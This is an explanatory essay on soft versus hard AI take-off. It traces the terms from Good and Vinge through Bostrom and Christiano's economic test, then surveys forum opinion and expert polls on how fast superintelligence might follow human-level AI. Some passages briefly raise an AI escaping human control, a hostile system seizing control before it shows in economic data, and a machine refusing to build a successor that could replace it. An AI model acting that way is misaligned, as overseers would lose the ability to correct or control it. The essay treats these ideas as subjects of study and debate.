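# Soft and hard AI take-off: why many people expect surges or gradual steps rather than one date

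## What is a take-off, and what makes one soft or hard?

A take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A soft take-off lasts years or decades, so people can see it happening and respond. A hard take-off lasts days to months and leaves little time to respond. Philosophers, economists, programmers and science-fiction writers have argued since at least 1998 about which to expect, and they still disagree about where a take-off begins and ends.

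The distinction matters when someone asks in what year AI will transform the world. A single year is a sensible answer if the take-off is hard, since nearly everything happens within that year. A soft take-off may begin in one decade and finish in the next, so choosing any year in between is somewhat arbitrary. Someone who declines to name a date may therefore have quite a definite view of how the change will go, but one that a single date can't describe.

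### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best people at nearly all of them. A take-off is roughly the transition from AGI to superintelligence. Neither has a sharp boundary. An AI could outdo every professor at proving theorems and still fail at office chores, and two people who agree on everything it can do might disagree on whether it is AGI.

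The idea that a take-off might be short is older than the term. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, in which ability grows at an accelerating rate because AI is improving AI. He thought someone would more likely than not build such a machine by the end of the twentieth century.

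Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, quoted Good's argument and extended it in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence, either through AI or by enhancing human minds, and called this event the Singularity. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

The word "singularity" has caused confusion, partly because writers have used it for a speed of progress, the arrival of a superhuman mind and a limit on what people can foresee. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, often because it goes to infinity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already reported a conversation in which John von Neumann used the word for the point towards which ever-accelerating technical progress seemed to be heading. Vinge thought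 von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the idea. When Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, asked him what the term meant, Vinge gave another reason for the name: things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later, in reply to critics, he insisted that nothing has to become infinite and conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness.

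None of these meanings specifies how long the change takes, so anyone who wanted to argue about speed needed separate terms for it. In 1998, Vinge summarized his position in two claims, neither of them about speed: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result if technical progress continues, and the progress that follows will be harder for people to understand than past advances were. In the mailing-list posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the economist Robin Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast the changes would come but did not make them part of his concept.

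### Where "soft" and "hard" came from

Vinge had been writing about the singularity for years before the terms "soft take-off" and "hard take-off" became attached to it. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. The 1993 essay describes a hard take-off without using the term, wondering what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. The 1995 interview contains neither label.

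Both labels were in use by September 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technology. Hanson's own comment contrasted Vinge's expectation of rapid acceleration with a "soft take-off" that would take "about a century". Vinge used both terms in his replies. He wrote that a soft take-off would be far safer and that he hoped for one, and he worried about a hard take-off in the middle of an arms race. Neither man explained the terms at any length, which suggests that their readers already knew them, but the exchange does not show who coined them.

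During the open discussion in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998), the man most closely associated with the idea of a sudden singularity, sorted the possible futures into no singularity, a hard take-off and a soft take-off. He then ranked some scenarios by likelihood, while calling it foolish to bet. He ranked a "very hard takeoff" through fine-grained distributed systems, meaning great numbers of small connected devices, as the most likely. His second choice was no singularity, because engineers never learn to manage software of the necessary complexity. Two scenarios tied for third: the enhancement of human intelligence, and a "gentle" path in which human society and its machines slowly merge into something like a single organism.

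Vinge (2005) properly defined both terms in a talk seven years later. In his definition, a soft take-off is a transition that takes years, perhaps with its beginning and end open to debate. A hard take-off takes a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", and has no obvious precursors. He compared its warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. He dreaded a hard take-off because an event so abrupt would resemble a natural disaster more than a social change, and might be beyond any rational planning. He could be hopeful about a soft take-off. He also thought that better tools for human thinking might help researchers keep up with events as they sped up, even if the tools did nothing to slow them down.

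The hundred-hour take-off was never the consensus view, even among people who took the singularity seriously. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Orban recalls a 2008 interview in which Vinge acknowledged that most of his peers did not share this view and argued only that it was not entirely implausible.

Later writers moved the boundaries. The community reference site LessWrong counts a take-off of years or decades as soft and one of minutes, days or months as hard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), preferred three classes:

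- A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries. Governments have time to notice, argue, set up new institutions and correct mistakes.
- A moderate take-off lasts months or years. People can react, but they have little time to test different responses or to solve hard problems of coordination.
- A fast take-off lasts minutes, hours or days. Nobody has time to deliberate, so the outcome depends on preparations that people made beforehand.

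These schemes classify the same take-off differently. A six-month take-off is hard for LessWrong but moderate for Bostrom. A three-year take-off is soft for LessWrong, and for Vinge in 2005, but moderate for Bostrom. Two people who disagree over whether a take-off will be "fast" may therefore disagree only about what the word means.

### Four questions inside one pair of words

Even when people agree on units, they tend to use "soft" and "hard" to answer four different questions at once: when the take-off starts, how long it lasts, whether progress comes in jumps, and whether one project or many are in front.

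People most often confuse the speed of a take-off with its start date. Forecasters use "timelines" to mean the wait until AI reaches some level, such as AGI. A long wait can precede a very short take-off. In 1993, Vinge allowed up to 37 years for superhuman intelligence to arrive, and then perhaps days for the old rules to collapse. It could also be that AGI is close but superintelligence takes another fifty years. So you can't tell whether someone expects a soft or a hard take-off just from knowing that they expect AGI soon.

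The length of a take-off depends on which events mark its start and end. In an invented example, an AI matches typical office workers in January 2030, matches the best scientists in June 2030, and is far beyond all of them in 2040. If the take-off starts in January 2030, it is hard if it ends five months later, when the AI matches the best scientists, but soft if it ends ten years later, when the AI is far beyond them. Two people could therefore agree about every event and still disagree about whether the take-off was hard or soft. LessWrong's definition ends the take-off when an AI is capable enough to control the fate of civilisation, which makes the take-off longer than it would be under a definition with an earlier end point.

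Take-offs also differ in whether progress jumps, meaning that a single step brings an advance that would have taken many years at the earlier pace. A take-off can be short without any jump if the curve gets steep enough. It can also be long and include many jumps, each followed by slow years, which people living through it would probably describe as a series of surges. The curve for what AI can do may also differ from the curve for change in the wider world. In the 1998 exchange, the philosopher Max More doubted that everything would change within hours, days or weeks of the first greater-than-human intelligence. AI's abilities can jump while offices, hospitals and factories change gradually, because putting new abilities to use still depends on money, institutions and physical construction.

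How many projects lead a take-off is a separate question from how fast it happens, although some definitions imply an answer. LessWrong describes a hard take-off as a local increase in capability, which suggests that one system pulls ahead of the rest of the world. In 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held a long online debate about AIs that improve their own capabilities, and much of their disagreement was about whether a single system would lead. Yudkowsky thought that one system could race ahead on its own, which he called "foom". Hanson expected improvements to spread through a wide economy of competing firms. Even a hard take-off need not have a single leader. In Vinge's grimmest picture of one, two states with military programmes spy on each other, and their race ends in a few hours of reckless gambles. The very hard take-off that he rated most likely runs through a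 multitude of small devices, with no single machine at its centre.

### Christiano's test

Most of these definitions rest on judgements about intelligence, which are hard to settle. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested a more measurable test based on world output, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. A take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

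If output doubles in $T$ years, the yearly growth rate $g$ satisfies $(1+g)^T = 2$, so $g = 2^{1/T} - 1$. This gives about 19% a year for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. At 3% a year, a fairly ordinary rate for the modern world economy, doubling takes about 23 years. Both of Christiano's thresholds are therefore far outside normal experience, and even his "slow" take-off includes four years of growth at about six times the ordinary rate.

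The word "before" is essential because any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling will also show a doubling. Only a four-year period that ends before the one-year doubling begins can count. Suppose world output grows at 3% a year until it doubles in twelve months. In any four years before that, it grows by about 13%, far short of doubling, so this take-off is fast.

Now take a world in which each doubling needs half as long as the one before it:

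| Length of the doubling | Average growth per year | Ends in year | World output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% | 8 | 2 |
| 4 years | 19% | 12 | 4 |
| 2 years | 41% | 14 | 8 |
| 1 year | 100% | 15 | 16 |

A smooth formula fits all of these points: output in year $t$ is $16/(16-t)$, with no jump before year 16. The four-year doubling ends in year 12 and the first one-year doubling begins in year 14, so the take-off is slow by Christiano's test. The last stretch would still feel extremely fast to anyone living through it, because annual output rises by 8 units between years 14 and 15, compared with 7 units over the previous fourteen years. The formula goes to infinity in year 16, which mathematicians call a singularity, although a real economy would reach some physical limit first.

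A smooth take-off can still be fast in the everyday sense, because smoothness only guarantees that smaller changes come before bigger ones, however short the time between them. Under Christiano's test, a take-off still counts as slow if world output grows by 19% a year for four years and then by 100% in the fifth. Only five years then separate the first clear acceleration from the end of the first one-year doubling, which might be enough time for one parliamentary election and one major law.

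The test has an advantage: people with opposite theories of intelligence could agree on the result by looking at the same published statistics. But it measures AI's effect on the economy, which can differ from what AI is able to do. A laboratory might build a superintelligence and keep it out of commercial use, or regulators and building times might hold back growth for years after the ability exists. And if a hostile system took control before it had done much for the economy, there would be no warning in the output figures. Christiano's measure suits questions about how visibly the world will change before superintelligence arrives, but it is only a rough proxy for how quickly AI passes from human level to superintelligence.

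### The quarrel over "slow take-off"

Some people who find Christiano's distinction useful are annoyed by his label "slow", mainly because listeners take it to mean that the change is far away. But in his slow scenario, AI affects the world sooner and more than in the fast one, because systems well short of superintelligence already transform the economy. In the fast scenario, the world looks fairly normal until late in AI's development.

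Some critics also think a slow take-off could reach superintelligence sooner than a fast one. If useful AI arrives gradually, companies will use it for AI research along the way, and each generation will speed up work on the next. They won't have that help until the end if ability arrives all at once. This is a conjecture about how self-improvement would work and could easily be wrong, but it shows that a slow take-off isn't necessarily a late one. The critics fear that officials who don't know the technical meaning of "slow take-off" will believe they have time to spare.

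They have proposed several replacements. "Smooth" and "sharp" describe the shape of the curve, as do "continuous" and "discontinuous". "Soft" and "hard" have a longer history and are harder to mistake for a claim about dates. Each pair has its opponents. One objection is that "smooth" and "soft" sound comfortable, as though ordinary people would have time to adjust, when in the table above they would not. Neither word conveys duration well, although many people in the debate care most about duration.

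Others would drop paired terms like "soft" and "hard" altogether, because they think a choice between two options conveys too little about a process with several stages. They would rather name a starting event and a finishing event and give the number of years between them, for instance two years from the first AI that triples the pace of research to the first that makes the best human scientists unnecessary. This phrasing is clumsy, and few people outside the field would use it, but it makes it much less likely that two people will use the same word for different futures.

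## What do people say in their own words about how change will arrive?

Few people outside the field use the definitions above. When magazine readers or forum members talk about how powerful AI will arrive, they say that it will creep in, that it will come in steps, that it will happen overnight, that it has already started, or that it will never happen. Some people say two of these in the same comment.

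Almost all of this material comes from people who chose to comment because the subject interests or annoys them, and pseudonyms often hide whether they are lay people or researchers. A thread is good evidence that somebody holds a view for a particular reason, but it is nearly useless for estimating how many people hold that view. This is partly because most people who find the subject silly don't open a thread called "The Singularity", so their views are mostly missing.

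Even with 1,787 answers, a September 2025 reader poll by the science website Live Science gives very little information about how fast people expect change, because it asked what should be done. The poll, reported in *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, asked whether AI should go as far as the singularity, which it described as the point where AI becomes superintelligent, can improve itself and can escape human control. Of those who answered, 46% wanted to stop AI development now, 30% wanted to delay it until proper safeguards exist, 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5% thought it didn't matter because we will never get there. (These add up to 90%.) Someone who voted to stop might fear a takeover within a week or thirty years of job losses.

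The readers' comments have the same limitation. One reader wrote, "It is too late," and most commenters apparently agreed that AI has gone too far for anyone to delay it, but people can be too late to stop a slow process as well as a fast one. Another reader worried about a disaster that would not require a take-off, with AI "simply crowding us out" as millions or billions of AI agents displace people, even if none of them ever surpasses human intelligence.

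### Slow build-up

People who expect slow change mostly think that companies, governments and customers will move slowly, however fast the technology advances. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued about this in mid-2026. Its author, Scott Alexander, had defined AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. He gave a 25% chance that the "diffusion gap", the time between AGI's arrival and AI actually doing half of those jobs, would be less than three years, and a 50% chance that it would be less than ten.

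One reader offered a bet, arguing that employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by the end of 2027 if AGI arrived on time. Others thought this didn't follow, because contracts run for years, switching is risky, and a controlled demonstration is a long way from a system a business can plug in. One said their company no longer hires junior engineers but will probably keep the ones it has, because firing people is so unpleasant. If many firms do the same, the first sign of change will be fewer job adverts, which people won't remember as happening on a particular date.

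Another reader multiplied Alexander's two figures and got a one-in-sixteen chance that AI will do half of all knowledge work by 2030. Multiplying them is valid only if the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, which someone else in the thread doubted. Still, these readers distinguished what AI can do from what companies do with it.

Similar reasoning appears in Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, an open survey that the futurist David Wood compiled, apparently in 2023. Wood said it was not an opinion poll. He asked 26 questions, published comments that he thought would improve the discussion, and invited people to revise their answers after reading one another's. In one question, he asked when AGI would be 50% likely to exist. Participants could choose "already here", 3, 7, 15, 30 or 50 years, beyond 2200, beyond 2300, or never. The options did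 not include gradual arrival or any date between about 2073 and 2200.

People's comments were more flexible than the set answer choices. Tim Pendry was "doubtful of all such predictions". He thought the trend towards AGI was clear, but that predictable things usually take longer than enthusiasts expect because of "Clausewitzian friction in the overall system". Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, used "friction" for the small difficulties that make simple things hard in war, and similar difficulties could delay any technology. Chris Gledhill expected AI to run short of good training data as the internet filled up with AI-written text. That shortage would slow the growth of AI's abilities, and he expected laws and regulations to slow AI further.

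Some people think we will get used to AI as it arrives. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, someone predicted in December 2025 that 2026 would bring "No AGI moment" and that language models would start to feel like databases. The newsletter Ninzaverse's *stepping into the gentle singularity* describes a similar course with far more excitement: "No single moment where everything changes", just one impossible story after another while people adapt. Both are describing how change feels, though, and people can get used to quite rapid change.

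Tadasuke, who posted in *The Singularity* on the futurist forum Future Timeline between August and October 2024, makes the most numerical case for gradual change. Tadasuke recalled the bridges, graphics cards and video games of 2015 and 2018 and saw a "gradual evolution of everything". Tadasuke forecast that world output would grow by 3.5% a year and that computers would improve by 19% a year for the same energy and price. Over fifteen years, that would make the world about 67% richer and computers about 13.6 times better. Output would take around twenty years to double, compared with four years in Christiano's "slow" take-off.

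Tadasuke gave no date for the singularity. He expected no singularity "in the strictest sense", but predicted that some people in 2050 would say it had already happened, because they define it differently. Another member replied that Tadasuke was assuming the next ten years would be like the last ten, and ignoring everything now in laboratories. I think the reply has some force, since one of Tadasuke's reasons was that AI was wrong almost half the time. By mid-2026, a tech lead on Astral Codex Ten was reporting that the senior engineers at their company no longer wrote code by hand.

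Some of the case for slow change in these threads seems to have been written by AI. In the Hacker News thread *Why the Technological Singularity May Be a "Big Nothing"*, a user argued that superintelligence might matter less than people expect, and closed with a passage on gradual integration over "many years or even decades". The user said that an AI had helped write the essay, and that they had contributed the title, the first two arguments and major edits to the third. The passage on gradual integration is the fifth argument, so it presumably came from the AI. The two human arguments are that people will resist advice from a machine that claims to know better, and that they will never agree on whether a machine is superintelligent. If the second is right, people may not agree on a date even after the event.

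### Surges and stages

Other people expect progress to come in bursts, but they disagree about what causes them. In an *Ask HN* thread on Hacker News about early signs of a singularity, apparently from November 2021, a user called porkbrain predicted "a step function" instead of a runaway. Porkbrain reasoned that any machine design runs into diminishing returns, so progress stalls until a new design brings another jump and eventually another limit. Porkbrain added that a self-interested machine might be wary of building a better version of itself, in case the new version replaced it. Another user replied that a single distributed mind would be upgrading itself, so it would have nothing to fear, and porkbrain largely conceded.

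One Astral Codex Ten reader objected to spreading job losses evenly over a decade, because progress might be "lumpy, not smooth", with a few quiet years, then very fast replacement of workers, then more quiet years. Another attributed such bursts to recessions, arguing that most companies ignore new technology until a recession forces them to cut costs. This reader called the pattern "punctuated equilibria", a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability broken by short periods of rapid change. On this view, the next recession would start like any other, with output falling and unemployment rising, but afterwards output would recover while unemployment stayed high.

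That comment is one of the few in these threads that someone could check against published statistics. It also treats the surge as almost independent of progress in the technology. Even if AI improved at a steady rate, the year in which it transformed office work would depend on the business cycle.

In a third version, change comes in stages instead of bursts, so people don't give just one date. Cyber_Rebel, on Future Timeline, preferred to view AGI as "a series of 'steps'" or pieces that come together at the end, with planning and goal-setting as one piece. In Wood's survey, a participant called bioshok gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate 99.9% of white-collar tasks within five years, and thought such an AI could feasibly become AGI within another three. A Hacker News user wrote in early 2025 that, with luck, some companies might soon have something they would label AGI,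 but that there might be "quite a distance" from there to a singularity.

Writing on Hacker News in February 2026, jodrellblank listed AGI, enhanced human minds, self-replicating nanomachines and simulated brains as different things that people mean by "singularity". Each could arrive in a different decade, or not at all. For jodrellblank, the singularity is "not a specific cutoff time, but a trend" in which the future gets harder to predict over shorter and shorter periods. Such a trend, like urbanisation, has no single year.

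### One sudden event

Most arguments for sudden change are about AI improving itself. A commenter on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, wrote that the singularity "doesn't look like the singularity until it does". The commenter described exponential growth as barely noticeable until it reaches a certain point and "rockets up".

Exponential growth has no special point at which it takes off, though people commonly picture it that way. If something doubles every year, it grows from 1 to 1,024 in ten years, and three quarters of that growth comes in the last two. On a chart of the first twenty years, three quarters of the growth again comes in the last two, and the first decade looks flat. The bend appears near the right-hand edge wherever the chart ends. A curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking, like the earlier example that goes to infinity in year 16, does have a special date, but the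 commenter would need a reason to expect that kind of curve.

Someone in the Hacker News thread on early signs made the simpler argument that there won't be any, because a machine either can improve itself without limit or can't. Another user replied that human engineers would be improving the machine before it could improve itself, so people would see it go from much worse than an engineer to slightly worse, then similar, then better. A third expected the first self-improving system to crash or run out of resources. Both replies accept that runaway improvement is possible but dispute that it would come without warning.

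The case for sudden change is strongest against people who expect slow institutions to hold AI back. When the "Big Nothing" essay suggested that people would resist a superintelligence, one Hacker News user found this laughable, since such an AI "could outmaneuver any human system operating around it". Slow procurement and stubborn customers delay a product that needs permission, but they might not delay a system that can act without it. The comment doesn't address whether AI could get that far without first spending years as an ordinary product.

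Whether a change seems sudden can depend on who is experiencing it. One anonymous participant in Transpolitica's survey expected a fast transition, "especially from the perspective of relative outsiders". Another participant, Vid, thought that businesses were already so digital that AI would do in "not 150 years, but 5" what earlier mechanisation had done, and that mass unrest was inevitable. Yet when Wood asked about warning signs, Vid doubted that anyone would spot them, because wide adoption and "incremental changes" would come before any disaster. These views are compatible, since five years of small steps would count as a soft take-off under most of the definitions above but would still be a catastrophe for somebody halfway through a career.

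### Already under way, or never

Instead of predicting a date, some people say the change has already happened. In the early-signs thread, a user wrote that from the perspective of people 100,000 years ago "we already are" in a singularity. Another Hacker News user, in February 2026, accepted that language models aren't AGI and may not lead to it, but pointed to how much the world had changed. Webcams were barely a thing in 2000, the user wrote, and now there is a recording of almost anything on Earth. In the Hacker News thread *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a participant corrected the physics behind the metaphor, noting that the point of no return around a black hole is the event horizon, not the singularity, and that on the usual view nothing dramatic happens to an observer who crosses it.

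The blog essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) puts this view in statistical terms. It fits curves to several measures of AI progress and finds that only one points to a finite date: the number of research papers about "emergence", meaning new and surprising behaviour in AI systems. The essay concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people are panicking at an accelerating one, and that this "social singularity" is already happening. A count of papers is a poor measure of panic, because the size of a research field also depends on funding and fashion. But the essay does separate the progress of machines from people's reaction to it, which the forum arguments tend to merge.

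The answer "already under way" doesn't indicate how much change is left. Someone who dates the start to the Industrial Revolution could expect the rest to take two more years or two more centuries.

"Never" is just as ambiguous. Commenters on Slashdot's *Do you worry about the singularity?*, a reader poll from about 2014 with 10,974 votes, gave several reasons for it. One thought computers were just adding machines, so nobody could build a real AI. Another cited Wirth's law, the observation that software gets slower more quickly than hardware gets faster, and predicted that a brilliant AI would write ever more bloated code. On Hacker News in 2021, one political objection was that a singularity was "now impossible" because institutions were collapsing, and that the real task was to avoid destroying humanity this century.

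Some people who answer "never" still expect a lot to change, but they reject the term "AGI" or the comparison with people. A reader of Astral Codex Ten thought the concept of a "real" AGI would stop making sense as we got closer to it, and that people would end up saying humans and machines are intelligent in different ways. A pollster would have to record that answer as "no AGI".

### Who gets there first

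Many commenters bring up inequality, usually as a question of fairness. A Future Timeline member who supports using technology to enhance people, but is not rich, feared becoming "a lesser species" while the wealthy moved ahead. This member would rather nobody ever built AGI if it only put the rich further above everyone else. Another member replied that we might all be equally dead. In the Slashdot comments, someone worried that automation would add to decades of growing concentration of wealth within a country. Someone who had visited poor parts of Africa compared countries instead, and answered that living standards in rich ones looked remarkably well spread by comparison.

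Vid, a participant in Transpolitica's survey, asked Wood to add a question on inequality in access to computing power "within countries, across countries". Another participant thought that government agencies might have AGI before the public knew of it. A third noted that only a few countries make the necessary chips and could demand enormous benefits in exchange for access.

A few people suggest that unequal access will make change arrive at different times for different people. The person who started the early-signs thread on Hacker News imagined a singularity "at the opposite corner of the world" and asked how long it would take for anyone here to notice. In the "Big Nothing" thread, a user proposed replacing the one universal singularity with many "singulariums", bubbles of superior intelligence and technology that people outside can neither enter nor see. This user said the wealthy already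 live in some of them. The comment is eccentric, but it states the idea of several local singularities more directly than anything else in these threads.

A tech lead on Astral Codex Ten described a job "pretty much unrecognizable" from eighteen months earlier, in which a week's programming might now take a one-hour meeting and two hours of supervised AI work. A knowledge worker at a state agency replied that nothing had changed there in the same period, and that the agency might even go backwards because its IT department couldn't keep the software updated. A third reader, who works near the public sector, could use only a government chatbot at the office. While working from home one day, this reader used a personal laptop to give some public data to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and saved half an hour. All three could probably afford the same subscription. The difference between them was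 their employer, which neither "rich countries first" nor "rich people first" quite captures.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten (2023) expected AI to displace workers in some occupations before others. The reader argued that plumbers and nurses do work in the physical world that AI can't easily take over. The blog's readers are mostly bad at such work, so they should save money and prepare for involuntary early retirement. On this view, better-off people would be out of work first.

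### Thirty-two researchers

The clearest comparison between gradual and sudden expectations comes from experts. In Emerj's *How Will We Reach the Singularity?*, the market research company Emerj described how 32 researchers with PhDs, almost all of them in AI, expected computer intelligence to surpass human intelligence. The survey dates from the late 2010s, before ChatGPT. The researchers answered in free text and Emerj sorted the answers afterwards:

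| Expected route | Answers | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| "Intelligence creep" | 8 | None by 2035, one in 2036–2060, several after 2100 |
| Merger of people and machines | 5 | Two in 2021–2035, one in 2036–2060, two in 2061–2100 |
| AI modelled on the brain | 3 | One in 2021–2035, two between 2036 and 2060 |
| Intelligence explosion | 2 | Both in 2021–2035 |
| Brain emulation (copying a brain into a computer) | 1 | After 2100 |

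The remaining researchers thought it would never happen or gave answers that Emerj couldn't classify. Only the "creep" and "explosion" rows describe how change would unfold. The other rows describe a technology, which might arrive quickly or slowly.

Emerj's figures don't all match. It reports five answers as 19% of the total and two as 8%, which implies about 26 people. In Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?*, 45% chose a date before 2060, 34% chose a later one and 21% chose "likely never", which fits a total of 29. Emerj also divides "creep" into parts of 15%, 4% and 8%, which comes to seven people, not eight. Emerj admits that people who expect a singularity may have been more willing to take part.

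The gradualists reasoned much like the forum members. Andras Kornai pointed out that hardly anybody noticed when automatic switches replaced telephone operators, and said that the singularity "has already started". Keith Wiley rejected a sudden event "in a matter of days or weeks" but expected AI to rise steadily beyond human levels. By contrast, Michael Bukatin expected people to create artificial programmers that could work on improving artificial programmers, which is Good's 1965 argument applied to software. Among those who said never, Roger Schank called the singularity "nonsense", while Noel Sharkey thought machines would keep getting more intelligent but in a direction "orthogonal to that of humans".

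Both believers in an explosion expected it by 2035, and none of the eight gradualists did. With only ten people, this could be luck, but that is unlikely. If two of the ten had picked early dates at random, both would have been in the explosion group one time in 45.

Even if the difference is real, it doesn't follow that gradual change starts later. Sean Holden, one of the gradualists, expected many incremental steps and also thought there was "a very long way left to go". A researcher who finds the problem hard has a reason to expect both small steps and a late finish. Gradualists also tend to give late dates because the question asks when machines surpass people. Someone who expects a long process will naturally name a year near its end, although Kornai could have named the year of the interview.

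Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked experts about life in 2040. Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a communications scholar, expected AI to force a massive restructuring of the economy, with taxes moving from individuals to corporations and governments supporting people who no longer work. He wrote that the restructuring would not be complete by 2040, "but we will be on the way there".

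## How long do surveyed people expect the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take?

Forum threads show why some people expect a slow build-up and others a sudden event, but surveys are needed to estimate how many people hold each view. Since 2012, researchers have repeatedly asked AI specialists how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Pollsters have mostly asked the public when AI will reach some level or what effect it will have had by some year, which doesn't show how abrupt a change people expect.

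### Polls of the public

The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* contains the nearest thing to a public forecast of take-off. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey collected 3,500 responses from nationally representative samples of US adults, in three waves in 2021 and 2023. The median forecasts were two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI and superintelligence.

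The survey medians don't show that the typical American expects superintelligence to follow human-level AI at once, because subtracting one median from the other doesn't give the typical gap. Suppose three people answer. The first expects human-level AI in one year and superintelligence in five. The second expects both in five years. The third expects human-level AI in five years and superintelligence in thirty. Both medians are five years, but two of the three people expect a gap, of four and twenty-five years.

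The survey also didn't define the three terms, so respondents could have taken "superintelligence" to mean almost anything. Specialists often treat AGI and human-level AI as nearly the same thing, so the three-year gap between them may only reflect how people who have never had to define the terms understand them.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, got dates that are further apart. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49% of US adults expect expert-level AI within two years, and 49% expect superhuman AI within five. (The institute describes the first 49% as a majority.) This looks like a typical gap of about three years, which would be a soft take-off, but subtracting one group result from another again doesn't show the gap that individual respondents expect. Respondents who thought superhuman AI would arrive overnight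 in the fifth year also had no way to say so.

Other polls address this question less directly. *A New Age of Enlightenment?* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) combined a canvassing of experts with an October 2023 Ipsos poll of 1,021 US adults. In the poll, 31% expected AI to have equally good and bad effects on daily life, 29% expected mostly bad effects, 17% expected mostly good ones and 23% didn't know. Most of the other questions were about AI's effects by 2040. People could give any of these answers whether they expected AI to arrive gradually or all at once.

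### Within two years, or within thirty?

Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked specialists about this much more directly in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In their 2012 and 2013 questionnaire, they avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" that might have linked it to particular groups or opinions. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

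Respondents had to assume that such AI would exist at some point. They then gave the probability that, within two years and within thirty years after that, there would be AI that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. (The means were 19% and 62%.) Of 549 people invited, 170 answered, in four groups:

| Group | Answered | Median for 2 years | Median for 30 years |
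|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

The combined 75% estimate for superintelligence within thirty years is high largely because 42% of the answers came from attendees of the AGI conferences, who were already committed to general intelligence as a research goal. The typical respondent among the most-cited authors put the chance at 50%. The groups differ much less on the chance of superintelligence within two years, for which every group's median was 15% or lower.

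The median respondent's 10% chance of a take-off within two years is an upper limit on the chance of a hard take-off. It covers both a take-off of three weeks and one of twenty-three months, and only the first is clearly hard, so the chance given to a hard take-off was probably below 10%. The 75% chance of a take-off within thirty years is harder to interpret because it includes all the faster take-offs too. The remaining 25% covers both a take-off of more than thirty years and one that never finishes.

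AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since asked a similar question of much larger samples. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those with working email addresses. Only 282 answered the question about superintelligence, because the survey randomly assigned different questions to different people.

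AI Impacts set a much higher starting point than Müller and Bostrom had. Here "high-level machine intelligence" meant that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The end point was higher too: AI "vastly better than humans at all professions", which respondents could take to mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the 2023 answers with those from two earlier editions:

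| Survey | Median for 2 years | Median for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The drop from 75% to 50% may not reflect a change of mind, since both the wording and the people changed. A better comparison is from 2016 to 2023, when the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance moved from 2061 to 2047, but the two-year median stayed at 10%. Researchers seem to expect a take-off to start fourteen years sooner, but not to be any more abrupt.

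The steady median of 10% is only moderate evidence that opinion on abruptness didn't change, because people like round numbers and a median can stay the same while many individual answers change.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business article, the analysis covered 1,580 people and the even-chance date moved to 2042. As before, researchers gave a far later date when asked about jobs instead of tasks. The survey team thought it had probably under-sampled researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used for recruitment.

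### Do researchers believe the intelligence-explosion argument?

Some of the researchers in the 2023 survey got a question about the reasoning behind a hard take-off. They read a short argument: if AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up technology, including AI itself, and within five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster. AI Impacts asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, and 299 people answered:

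| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

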